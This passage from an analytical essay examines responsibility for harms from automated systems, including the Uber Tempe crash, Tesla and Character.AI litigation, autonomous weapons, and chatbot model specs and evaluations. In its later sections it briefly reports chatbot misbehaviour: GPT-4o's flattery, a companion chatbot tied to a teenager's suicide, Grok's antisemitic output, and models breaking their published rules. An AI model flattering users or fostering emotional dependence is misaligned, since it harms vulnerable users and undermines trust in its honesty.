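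"Who is responsible?" can mean who caused the harm, who deserves blame, who owes an explanation or who owes compensation. The answers often differ. A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail may cause a crash without deserving blame. The driver still owes the police an explanation, and the driver's insurer may owe compensation. Someone who drives home drunk and hits nobody deserves blame but owes no compensation.

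Uber settled with Herzberg's family 11 days after the crash, on terms it didn't disclose (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). The settlement may have dealt with compensation, but it didn't explain the crash. Most of what the public knows about the car's software comes from the NTSB, which doesn't assign blame. American law bars its reports as evidence in damages suits. Investigators can therefore find out why a crash happened while someone else decides who should pay for it.

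### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers think that with learning machines there may be nobody left to blame. Andreas Matthias made the argument in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could act unpredictably, the commander didn't choose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense. The argument has two premises:

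1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they could foresee it and had control over it.
2. Nobody has both foresight and control over what a learning machine does once it is in use.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up autonomous machines or accept that no person is responsible for the harm they cause. Sparrow argued that it is wrong to fight a war with weapons if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

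#### Foreseeing the kind of harm

The first premise is plausible only if "foresee" means foreseeing the kind of harm. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground can't predict which child will pick it up, or when, but clearly deserves blame.

When the premise is read this way, the second premise is often false. Suppose a commander releases 500 autonomous weapons, each with a 2% chance of attacking a civilian by mistake. The commander should expect about ten mistaken attacks, and the chance that there will be none is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. The commander can foresee this without knowing which weapons will go wrong, and also controls whether to release them, where and for how long.

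Uber was in a similar position. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The company had trained operators for this. Uber therefore had good reason to expect that a pedestrian would one day cross in front of a car that handled such pedestrians badly, even though nobody could have predicted that the software would classify Herzberg as a vehicle and then as a bicycle.

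Blame depends on whether a company took reasonable care, as well as on whether it foresaw the harm. Waymo can be nearly certain that its cars will eventually injure more people, but that alone doesn't make it wrong to run them.

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller use this point to play down the gap. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took proper precautions, and we accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for intelligent machines if the makers keep failures as rare as is technically feasible and keep the risk low both for each person and overall. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this argument comes close to assuming what needs to be shown. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but the dispute is about whether anyone can set such a standard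 for AI.

They are right about new kinds of failure, but Uber could have done better without a new theory of care. Its self-driving unit had no corporate safety plan and no dedicated safety manager, and had given that job to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. Uber could have copied the formal risk management systems that airlines and other transport companies had long used.

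There is still no one to blame when a careful company's machine causes a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. Such cases seem much rarer than Matthias feared, and they will probably become rarer with experience, because once a kind of failure has happened, companies have reason to expect it.

#### Spreading a decision over many people

Blame can also disappear even when no learning machine is involved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point to the older "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no individual seems to have done much wrong.

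Uber decided separately to have its software discard a pedestrian's tracking history, to have it pause before braking, and to put only one person in the car, and nobody had to approve all three decisions together. Each was easier to defend if the other safeguards worked. An engineer could tolerate a pause in braking because an operator was watching the road, and a manager could remove the second operator because the software was getting easier to supervise.

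#### Assigning responsibility in advance

A company could avoid a gap in responsibility by naming, before launch, someone who must answer for the whole system, as a captain answers for a ship. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) propose "shared responsibilization" as a solution to such gaps in medicine.

Appointing someone to answer for a system can settle who has to explain a failure and who has to pay for it, but it can't make that person blameworthy for harm they had no way of preventing. It does change what they could have prevented, because someone whose job is to know how the parts fit together has little excuse for not finding out. This works only if they can delay a launch or take the cars off the road. Otherwise, the company has only chosen in advance who will be unfairly blamed.

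### The last six seconds in Tempe

The NTSB reconstructed what the software and Vasquez did before the crash. Volvo, which built the car, simulated what its emergency braking system would have done. Uber switched that system off whenever Uber's software was driving.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Uber's radar detects Herzberg |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could see her |
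| 2.5 | Volvo's system would have sounded a warning |
| About 2 | Last chance to stop the car in time by braking fully |
| 1.4 | Volvo's system would have braked |
| 1.2 | Uber's software recognises the emergency and begins its one-second pause |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, and the software alerts Vasquez |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer |

In Volvo's simulation, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, mostly because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-enacted the crash on a track with a dummy, and the same model of car either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

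Uber switched Volvo's system off because its own radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one of two conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and left Volvo's system on. Uber's replacement was also weaker. It never braked harder than 0.71 g, although the car could reach about 0.92 g on that road.

#### The safety driver

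About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving that evening. If a second operator had looked down just as often, independently of her, both would have been looking down only about 12% of the time. A second operator would probably also have discouraged her from watching television.

Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely looked at the recordings. Vasquez had never received a reprimand and had earned a performance award a few months earlier.

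Her own conduct was still bad. Streaming records showed that a video was playing on her phone for the whole trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a messaging program Uber's employees used, on a work phone. If that is true, Uber deserves more of the blame, but she still wasn't watching the road.

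#### What happened to Uber and Vasquez

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County. Polk (2019), the county attorney there, wrote in a letter that a very thorough review had found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. Polk also warned that the video of the crash probably didn't show accurately what had happened, and recommended that an expert analyze what the person in the driver's seat could have seen.

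The case then went back to the first office, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

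The prosecutor and the lawyer could both be right. Anyone can put away a phone, so Vasquez deserves blame for not doing so. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, so a company with a fleet can be almost sure that some operator will stop paying attention, even though it can't predict which one. Uber's blame doesn't reduce hers, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them.

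### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the person operating it can take the blame even if they had little control over the failure. The operator then shields the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators switched off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and the operators relied on instruments that gave misleading readings. Managers had also known for weeks that a filter was causing trouble and chose not to shut the plant down.

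People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because investigators had found the fault before the story became widely known. In Tempe, by contrast, video of Vasquez looking down was on television within days, and the police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault".

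The Therac-25 also failed to do what its makers intended, whereas the systems at Three Mile Island mostly worked as designed. Investigators can point to a broken part, but when a car delays braking because somebody decided that it should, nothing has malfunctioned, and the most visible mistake is the operator's. Built-in moral choices may therefore be especially likely to create crumple zones.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. The software alerted her 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond, and to that extent Uber gave her a job she couldn't do. But she didn't need the alert to see a person crossing a lit road. She had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, so the courts blamed one of several people who deserved it.

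### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that the debate since Matthias has concentrated too much on blame. They distinguish four gaps:

- Culpability: nobody meets the conditions for blame, such as intention, foresight or control.
- Moral accountability: the people who build or use a system can't explain to one another why it acts as it does. Their example is a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a computer's diagnosis.
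- Public accountability: citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, for instance because a private contractor wrote the software behind its decision.
- Active responsibility: people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm in the first place, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it.

In the Tempe crash, the culpability gap was small because several people at Uber could have foreseen the danger. Moral accountability was mixed. Engineers could tell investigators why the software paused before braking, but it isn't clear that anyone at the company had ever had to explain how the pause, the disabled Volvo system and the single operator would work together.

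Arizona let Uber test without a safety-focused application, which left a gap in public accountability because no official had to justify the decision to the people who used those roads. Polk's letter left another gap by clearing the company after a death without giving the reasons a prosecutor owes the public.

Uber's worst failure was in active responsibility. With a proper safety department, it might have noticed how many safeguards it had removed, and the crash might not have happened.

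Santoni de Sio and Mecacci don't include compensation in their list. They treat it partly as something that blame makes possible, but the law often requires people to pay without finding them at fault. They also warn that a new liability rule can't solve the whole problem, and the main legal remedies support this warning.

### What the law can repair

| Remedy | Blame | Explanation | Prevention | Compensation |
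|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, through an earlier law |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Partly | Partly | Indirectly | Yes, if it survives appeal |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | No | Hardly | Indirectly | Settled privately |
| New EU product liability rules | No | Partly | Indirectly | Yes |
| Command responsibility | Sometimes | Partly | Partly | Rarely |
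| War torts (a proposal) | No | Partly | Indirectly | Yes |

#### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the 2024 Act, a company must take responsibility for how each car that the government authorises to drive itself behaves on the road. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't normally be prosecuted for how it drives. They remain responsible for things like insurance and seat belts, and must take over if the car signals them to and gives them enough time.

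This protection removes the most obvious crumple zone, because an alert 0.2 seconds before impact couldn't shift the blame to the user. But it covers only authorised cars, so a safety driver testing a prototype, like Vasquez, would still count as the driver.

The company takes on a continuing duty to keep the car safe, which addresses active responsibility. Officials can fine the company, order it to put things right or suspend its authorisation. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. A 2018 law makes the car's insurer pay victims when a self-driving car causes an accident, whether or not anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

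The Act is weakest at assigning blame. A company commits a crime if it hides or falsifies safety information, and a more serious one if somebody dies as a result. But it commits no such crime if it honestly discloses a badly chosen setting and the regulator approves it. The government plans to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

#### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

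The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. Letting drivers switch it on there was a built-in choice that put their convenience ahead of the safety of people on and beside those roads. Tesla replied that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that he alone was to blame.

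The jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo for Tesla's share of the harm, plus $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge upheld the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

The verdict against Tesla avoids the all-or-nothing result in Tempe. McGee had looked away from the road, as Vasquez had, but jurors could hold him mostly responsible and still make Tesla pay for its part. Punitive damages are also a form of blame, although no individual at Tesla has to accept any.

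Tesla has appealed. Business groups told the appeals court in July that the verdict would create a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief supporting Tesla. The objection has some merit, because jurors see one victim but not the people a design may have saved. But if companies were safe from lawsuits whenever their competitors were equally careless, none would have much reason to improve. An American appeals court rejected that defence in 1932, when tugboat owners argued that few other tugs carried radios.

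Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal appears undecided as of early December.

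#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app's design, such as weak age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Under product law, a manufacturer often has to pay for harm from a defect even if nobody can prove carelessness. The parents of Adam Raine make a similar claim against OpenAI.

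Design and expression are hard to separate in a chatbot. If a company trains its model to keep people talking, that goal is part of the design. But it harms users only through what the chatbot says to them, so a court that excluded those words completely would have little left to examine.

The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. The family may have received compensation, but no jury decided whether the design was defective, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts. The public also learned less about how the company had made its choices than it would have from a trial.

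#### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The harm can include medically recognised psychological damage, which matters for chatbots.

Several provisions seem designed for machines that learn. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. The maker remains liable for defects that arise later through updates under its control. If the case is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. The disclosure rule narrows the explanation gap, though mostly for people who sue.

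Matthias's problem returns because a maker can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. EU countries may limit this defence. Where it applies, the victim of an unforeseeable failure bears the loss. It seems the company should bear it instead, since it earns money from the risk and can insure against it.

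Product law is also hard to apply to machines that work as intended. Suppose the planning software keeps every car slightly too close to cyclists. An injured cyclist would have to show that the car was less safe than people are entitled to expect, but a few centimetres may look normal in a single case. The unfairness is spread across thousands of cyclists, most of whom are never hit and so have nothing to sue over.

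#### Command responsibility and war torts

Under the military law doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are guilty if they failed to prevent or punish war crimes that they knew, or should have known, their subordinates were committing.

The doctrine doesn't fit autonomous weapons well, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. A weapon can't have a guilty mind, so when it attacks a crowd by mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Prosecutors could still charge a commander who used the weapon knowing that it would hit civilians. But war crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and carelessness is often not enough, so criminal law closes the culpability gap only in the worst cases.

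The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a different remedy in *War Torts* (2016). A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, whether or not anyone has committed a crime. Under her proposal, a state would have to pay for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons, even if no soldier or programmer was guilty of anything. Victims wouldn't need to find the person who chose a threshold, and the state would have a financial reason to choose it carefully.

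The main difficulty is enforcement, because courts in one country generally can't order another state to pay for what its armed forces did in a war, and few governments would volunteer. American forces sometimes give money to the families of civilians they have killed, but they do so as a gesture of sympathy, without admitting liability. A rich state might also regard compensation as a fee for using unreliable weapons. That risk is a reason to keep criminal liability for reckless commanders, but it hardly justifies denying the families compensation.

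The war torts Crootof proposes would still cover only violations of the law. After a lawful strike, the commander has committed no crime and the state would owe no compensation, even if the army expected civilian deaths and decided in advance to accept them.

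## Making the choices visible and open to challenge

Lawsuits and prosecutions usually begin after a machine has hurt somebody. If the people at risk could see a setting and object to it, its owner might change it before it did any damage.

A choice is explicit if its makers have written it down where outsiders can find and understand it. A machine is explainable if somebody can find out why it acted as it did in a particular case. A choice is contestable if the people it affects can, in practice, challenge it and have it changed.

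People affected by a choice may be unable to challenge it even when it is explicit. Anyone can read the 2015 American instruction on estimating civilian casualties, including the factor of 0.25 for buildings in the outer half of the hazard area, but a family living in one of those buildings has nobody to ask for a different factor. The Austin school district, by contrast, could count the times Waymo's cars passed its buses, and complain, without seeing the software. Waymo recalled the software within months.

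Four questions help to compare the methods for exposing such choices:

- Does the method state what is given up, and by whom?
- Does it state how much?
- Who can object before the machine goes into use?
- Who can force a change?

| Method | What is given up | How much | Who can object beforehand | Who can force a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough) | Only if the authors consider each group separately | Sometimes | Assessors and regulators | A regulator, if the law requires its approval |
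| IEEE 7000 (a design standard built around people's values) | Usually | Rarely | People the company invites | The company |
| Delft framework (scores for a car's possible paths) | Yes | Yes, on an artificial scale | Nobody outside, as it stands | Whoever sets the weights |
| Article 36 review (a legal check on new weapons) | Rarely in public | Rarely in public | Government lawyers | The government |
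| Published rules for chatbots | Partly | Hardly ever | Anyone can comment | The company |

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with one broad claim, for example that a car can drive itself in Phoenix at night, and divides it into smaller claims, such as that the car detects pedestrians in the dark. Test results or analysis support each smaller claim. Reviewers then look for claims that lack support and hazards that nobody considered.

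Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. An operator can't run a platform there until the regulator has accepted its case, so the regulator can force a change.

A safety case exposes a moral choice only if its authors say for whom the system is safe. In 2019, a year after the Tempe crash, Uber published a framework for a safety case whose main claim was that its cars were acceptably safe on public roads. A car could be acceptably safe on average and still pass too close to cyclists. Zoe Porter and colleagues at the University of York have proposed adding an ethical argument, in which developers must also justify how the benefits and risks are distributed among the affected groups. That would answer the objection in theory, but there is little evidence yet of how it affects what companies build.

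A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the case was full of errors, had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, and had left about 40% of the hazards "open". He thought the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because of its long service record. A company whose cars rarely crash could easily make the same mistake.

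### Value-based engineering

The engineers' association IEEE published its standard 7000 in 2021. The method behind it, which its supporters call value-based engineering, begins before anyone has designed the product:

1. The company describes how people will use the product and who else it will affect.
2. It asks those people, or someone who can speak for them, about the product's benefits and harms, its effect on users' character, and any duties it might breach. These questions come from three traditions in moral philosophy.
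3. It groups the answers into values, ranks them and records them in a "value register".
4. Engineers turn the values into technical requirements and check them throughout development.

The question about character is especially useful for a companion chatbot. A team that asked just about benefits and harms might record only that users enjoy the conversations. The team is less likely to overlook dependence and quarrels with friends if it also asks what kind of person someone becomes after two years of nightly flattery.

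Ranking values doesn't settle how much of one to give up for another. A company that puts safety above comfort must still decide how many needless emergency stops a passenger should put up with. The standard is also voluntary. A company chooses whom to consult, and its managers approve the ranking. Most of the evidence for the method comes from case studies and exercises, some by people who helped develop it. This evidence suggests that teams using the method notice more concerns, but it can't show that the finished products harm fewer people.

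### Scoring a car's path

A method from Delft University of Technology makes explicit how much each person's interests count. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, score a car's possible paths by how well each fits the reasons of the people affected. They based their example on a Tesla that stayed behind a slow cyclist on a road where double lines prohibited overtaking.

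In their simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h and nobody is coming the other way. The car can stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. A policymaker wants it to keep to its lane, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants space and doesn't want a car following for long. The software scores each path from 0 to 1 for each person at every moment, then averages over the whole manoeuvre. The total is

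S = B × (w_P S_P + w_D S_D + w_C S_C),

where S_P, S_D and S_C are the scores for the policymaker, driver and cyclist, and the three weights add up to 1. B is a balance factor that equals 1 when the weights are equal and falls to 0 if anybody's weight is 0.

With equal weights, the path that passes closest to the cyclist scores highest and staying behind scores lowest. The formulas for the individual scores help explain why. Suppose a manoeuvre lasts ten seconds and the car spends two of them one metre inside the cyclist's safe distance. Taken alone, this lowers the cyclist's score by about 4%. If the car instead stays behind for five seconds after the driver's patience runs out, the driver's score drops by about 18%. Equal weights therefore don't guarantee equal concern, because the formulas already penalise a short delay more than a short period of danger. Averaging over the manoeuvre makes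 this worse, a problem the Munich planner avoids by using the most dangerous moment on each path.

Suryana and colleagues present the result as a tension that the framework reveals, not as a recommendation to break traffic law. They also found that small changes in the weights can abruptly switch the winning path, and they leave open who should choose the weights.

The balance factor is supposed to stop a designer from ignoring anybody, but it protects people less than it seems to. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number and can't change which path wins. Its only visible effect is to make every path score zero if somebody's weight is zero. Suryana and colleagues also report a balance of 0.487 for weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while their printed formula gives about 0.40. Outsiders can find such problems only because the researchers published the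 formula.

An examiner could also use the framework in reverse, watching which path a car picks and working out which weights would lead to it. This wouldn't require access to the manufacturer's code, but many sets of weights can favour the same path. So far the researchers have tried the framework on only one simulated scenario. They also wrote the cyclist's reasons themselves, and a real cyclist might care much more about a close pass.

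### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, buy or adopt a new weapon to check whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol, but has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

When reviewing a weapon, government lawyers first ask whether a treaty bans it outright. They then consider whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at military targets and limit its effects. They can reject the weapon or approve it with conditions, such as using it only away from towns. For an autonomous weapon, they also need test results showing how often it mistakes civilians for targets, and a software update can make those results out of date.

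A review happens before anybody is hurt, and a government that takes it seriously can stop a weapon. But states don't have to publish their reviews, and only a minority are known to conduct them regularly, so it is hard to tell how often a review has changed anything.

Lawyers can also apply only the law as it stands. In 1988, US Army lawyers concluded that using lasers against enemy soldiers would be lawful. Seven years later, states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people.

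The review also doesn't cover some of the most important choices. A limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike is an instruction to officers and can apply to any bomb, so a review of the bomb wouldn't cover it. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only proposes targets counts as a "means or method of warfare" that needs a review. If it doesn't, a state could comply with Article 36 without ever reviewing a system like Lavender.

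### Published rules for chatbots

Chatbot companies have published far more about their choices than armies have. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company wrote its rulebook mainly for people to read, partly so they can tell whether a surprising behaviour is intended or a mistake. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve them.

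The Spec separates firm rules from defaults. A user can ask ChatGPT to be blunt, for example, but can't switch off a rule at the highest level, which OpenAI calls "root". OpenAI added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties" in October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The section discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. A business that builds a companion on an OpenAI model therefore can't authorise the model to encourage dependence.

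OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that these often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

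OpenAI's Model Spec settles some conflicts. Under its rules, the model should be polite but not tell white lies that amount to sycophancy, so users know that honesty takes priority over comfort in such cases. But OpenAI doesn't publish how much each signal counts in training, so readers of the Spec couldn't have foreseen GPT-4o's flattery.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes the document as a crucial part of training and says it explains the reasons behind the company's intentions. According to *Claude's Constitution*, the document is the "final authority" on what the company wants Claude to be and is written mainly for Claude. It covers the general-access models, but some specialised models don't fully fit it.

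Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules are easier to use in a complaint, because a user can point to the one the chatbot broke. A description of good character may work better in situations nobody foresaw, but it is harder to prove that a reply wasn't wise or caring enough. The difference may be shrinking, since OpenAI, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, also asks models to use good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover.

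#### Whether the models follow the rules

OpenAI has tested its models against its own rules, the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 parts of the Spec. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

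The improvement since GPT-4o is probably real, although that model was trained before some of the rules existed. The exact figures are less meaningful because there are fewer than three conversations for each part of the Spec, and all of them count equally, however serious the subject. Writing three haiku when told to write only one counts as much as giving a dangerous reply. The highest-scoring model also did the grading, although people checked the marking guides against their own judgements.

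The test's conversations are simple, and Guo and Wolfe list longer and adversarial ones among future additions. Safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so a model could do well on the test and still fail someone who has confided in it for months.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, a 2025 paper by researchers from Anthropic and the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a harder test. The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values and put them to 12 models. The models gave substantially different answers to more than 70,000 of them. OpenAI's models broke OpenAI's rules much more often on requests where the 12 models disagreed. Published rules therefore seem to give the least guidance where the trade-offs are hardest.

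Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how well their models follow each rule, both before and after release, and explain serious violations. Otherwise a company could respond to public criticism by changing its rulebook but not its model. A general rulebook also wouldn't have revealed the unauthorised change that somebody made in July 2025 to the hidden instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok, after which Grok made frequent antisemitic comments.

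The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives officials more information than it gives the public. Companies that sign it must tell the EU's AI Office which principles a model should follow, how it should rank them, what it should refuse and what its hidden instructions are, according to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. But Chan notes that the duty to document whether a model complies probably covers only behaviour linked to systemic risks, such as harmful manipulation. It might not cover a chatbot that is slightly too flattering.

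More companies are writing such rules. Microsoft published its own in September 2026. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) offer guidance in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* because they found little from independent sources.

### Building in a way to object

European data protection law lets people contest certain decisions made entirely by software. In *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* (2019), the legal scholar Marco Almada argued that this right is of little use if the company adds an appeals process at the end, when nobody can reconstruct the decision or change the system that produced it. Almada argued that designers should build in ways to contest a system from the start.

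Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) reviewed earlier research on the subject and turned it into a framework, *Contestable AI by Design*. It includes explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let affected people or outside groups examine the system. It also includes open disagreement during development, so that objections can still influence the design. The proposals are sensible, but the review doesn't show that contestable systems treat people better.

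Most of these ideas fit decisions that somebody can reverse, such as a refused loan. If OpenAI wrongly bans a user, a human can restore the account. But a cyclist can't appeal while a car is passing, and a crash can't be reversed. For cars and weapons, people therefore need a way to challenge the setting itself. A cyclists' association could do this better than one cyclist, because it can collect reports of hundreds of close passes that each look harmless on their own.

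#### Incident reports

Reports of accidents and near misses give people evidence to challenge these choices. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and outsiders have used those reports to check companies' safety claims. But the requirement doesn't cover a car that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone, so the Austin school district's own count of those incidents was essential.

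Aviation has a broader system, in which NASA has collected confidential reports since 1976 from American pilots and others about dangerous situations, including many in which nobody was hurt. A similar system for self-driving cars could accept reports from pedestrians, who notice different things from the passengers. For chatbots, Chan suggests linking each published rule to known violations of it. But users often don't recognise that a chatbot has manipulated them, so a low number of complaints would be weak evidence that manipulation is rare.

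#### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried to let the public write a chatbot's rules in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans cast 38,252 votes on proposed rules and contributed 1,127 statements of their own. The researchers kept the statements with broad support across opinion groups, turned them into a "constitution" and trained a model on it.

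The public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and was about as capable. The experiment had only a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's rules.

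The method has a weakness when applied to built-in moral choices, because it keeps only what people agree on. The researchers dropped statements that divided the groups, such as one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. People easily agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind, but they are much more likely to disagree about what it should do when it can't be both. A company that keeps only the agreed rules still has to settle those cases itself.

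In 2025 OpenAI ran a larger programme, called "collective alignment", in which just over 1,000 people from several countries ranked alternative replies to sensitive requests and explained their rankings. OpenAI had a model rank the same replies according to its Model Spec, looked for disagreements between the two sets of rankings and turned them into possible changes to the Spec. About 1,000 people had already reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules in early pilot studies. These led to some changes, although Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* notes that the studies weren't yet representative.

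OpenAI accepted some of the participants' proposals and made several clarifications in September 2025. It rejected others, including a more permissive rule on political messages tailored to particular audiences, because it considered them too risky. A company shouldn't have to adopt every popular proposal, and explaining a refusal lets critics respond to its reasons. But the participants couldn't overrule OpenAI. Participants in Britain's consultation on safety principles for self-driving cars can't overrule the government either, though the government answers to voters.

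### A record for each choice

A company or army could write a short record of each important choice, whatever method it uses. These three examples use settings discussed earlier. The reasons given for the weapon and the chatbot are inferences.

| | Car | Weapon | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Uber's test car waited one second before braking in an emergency | Under the 2015 US instruction, a commander could attack without images from the past 90 days, after a warning | ChatGPT can alert a trusted contact only if the user has named one |
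| Who loses by it | People in the road: at 39 mph, the car travels about 17 metres in that second | People in a building whose use has changed; the number is unknown | Users in danger who never named anyone; the number is unknown |
| Reason | False alarms could make the car manoeuvre violently | Some targets won't wait for new images | Users should decide who learns about their distress |
| Owner | No single person, as far as the investigation shows | The Joint Chiefs for the rule, the commander for each attack | OpenAI |
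| Route for objections | None for pedestrians | None for residents before an attack | Comments to OpenAI, which doesn't have to act on them |

Writing down Uber's choice would have shown that nobody clearly owned it. An owner might have noticed how many other safeguards Uber had removed.

The record for the weapon needs to include the share of buildings in old target files that have since changed use, a figure outsiders don't have. The military could estimate it by checking a sample of the files against new images. If the share were 2%, a commander would know that about one in fifty attacks on unchecked buildings might hit something like a school or a home.

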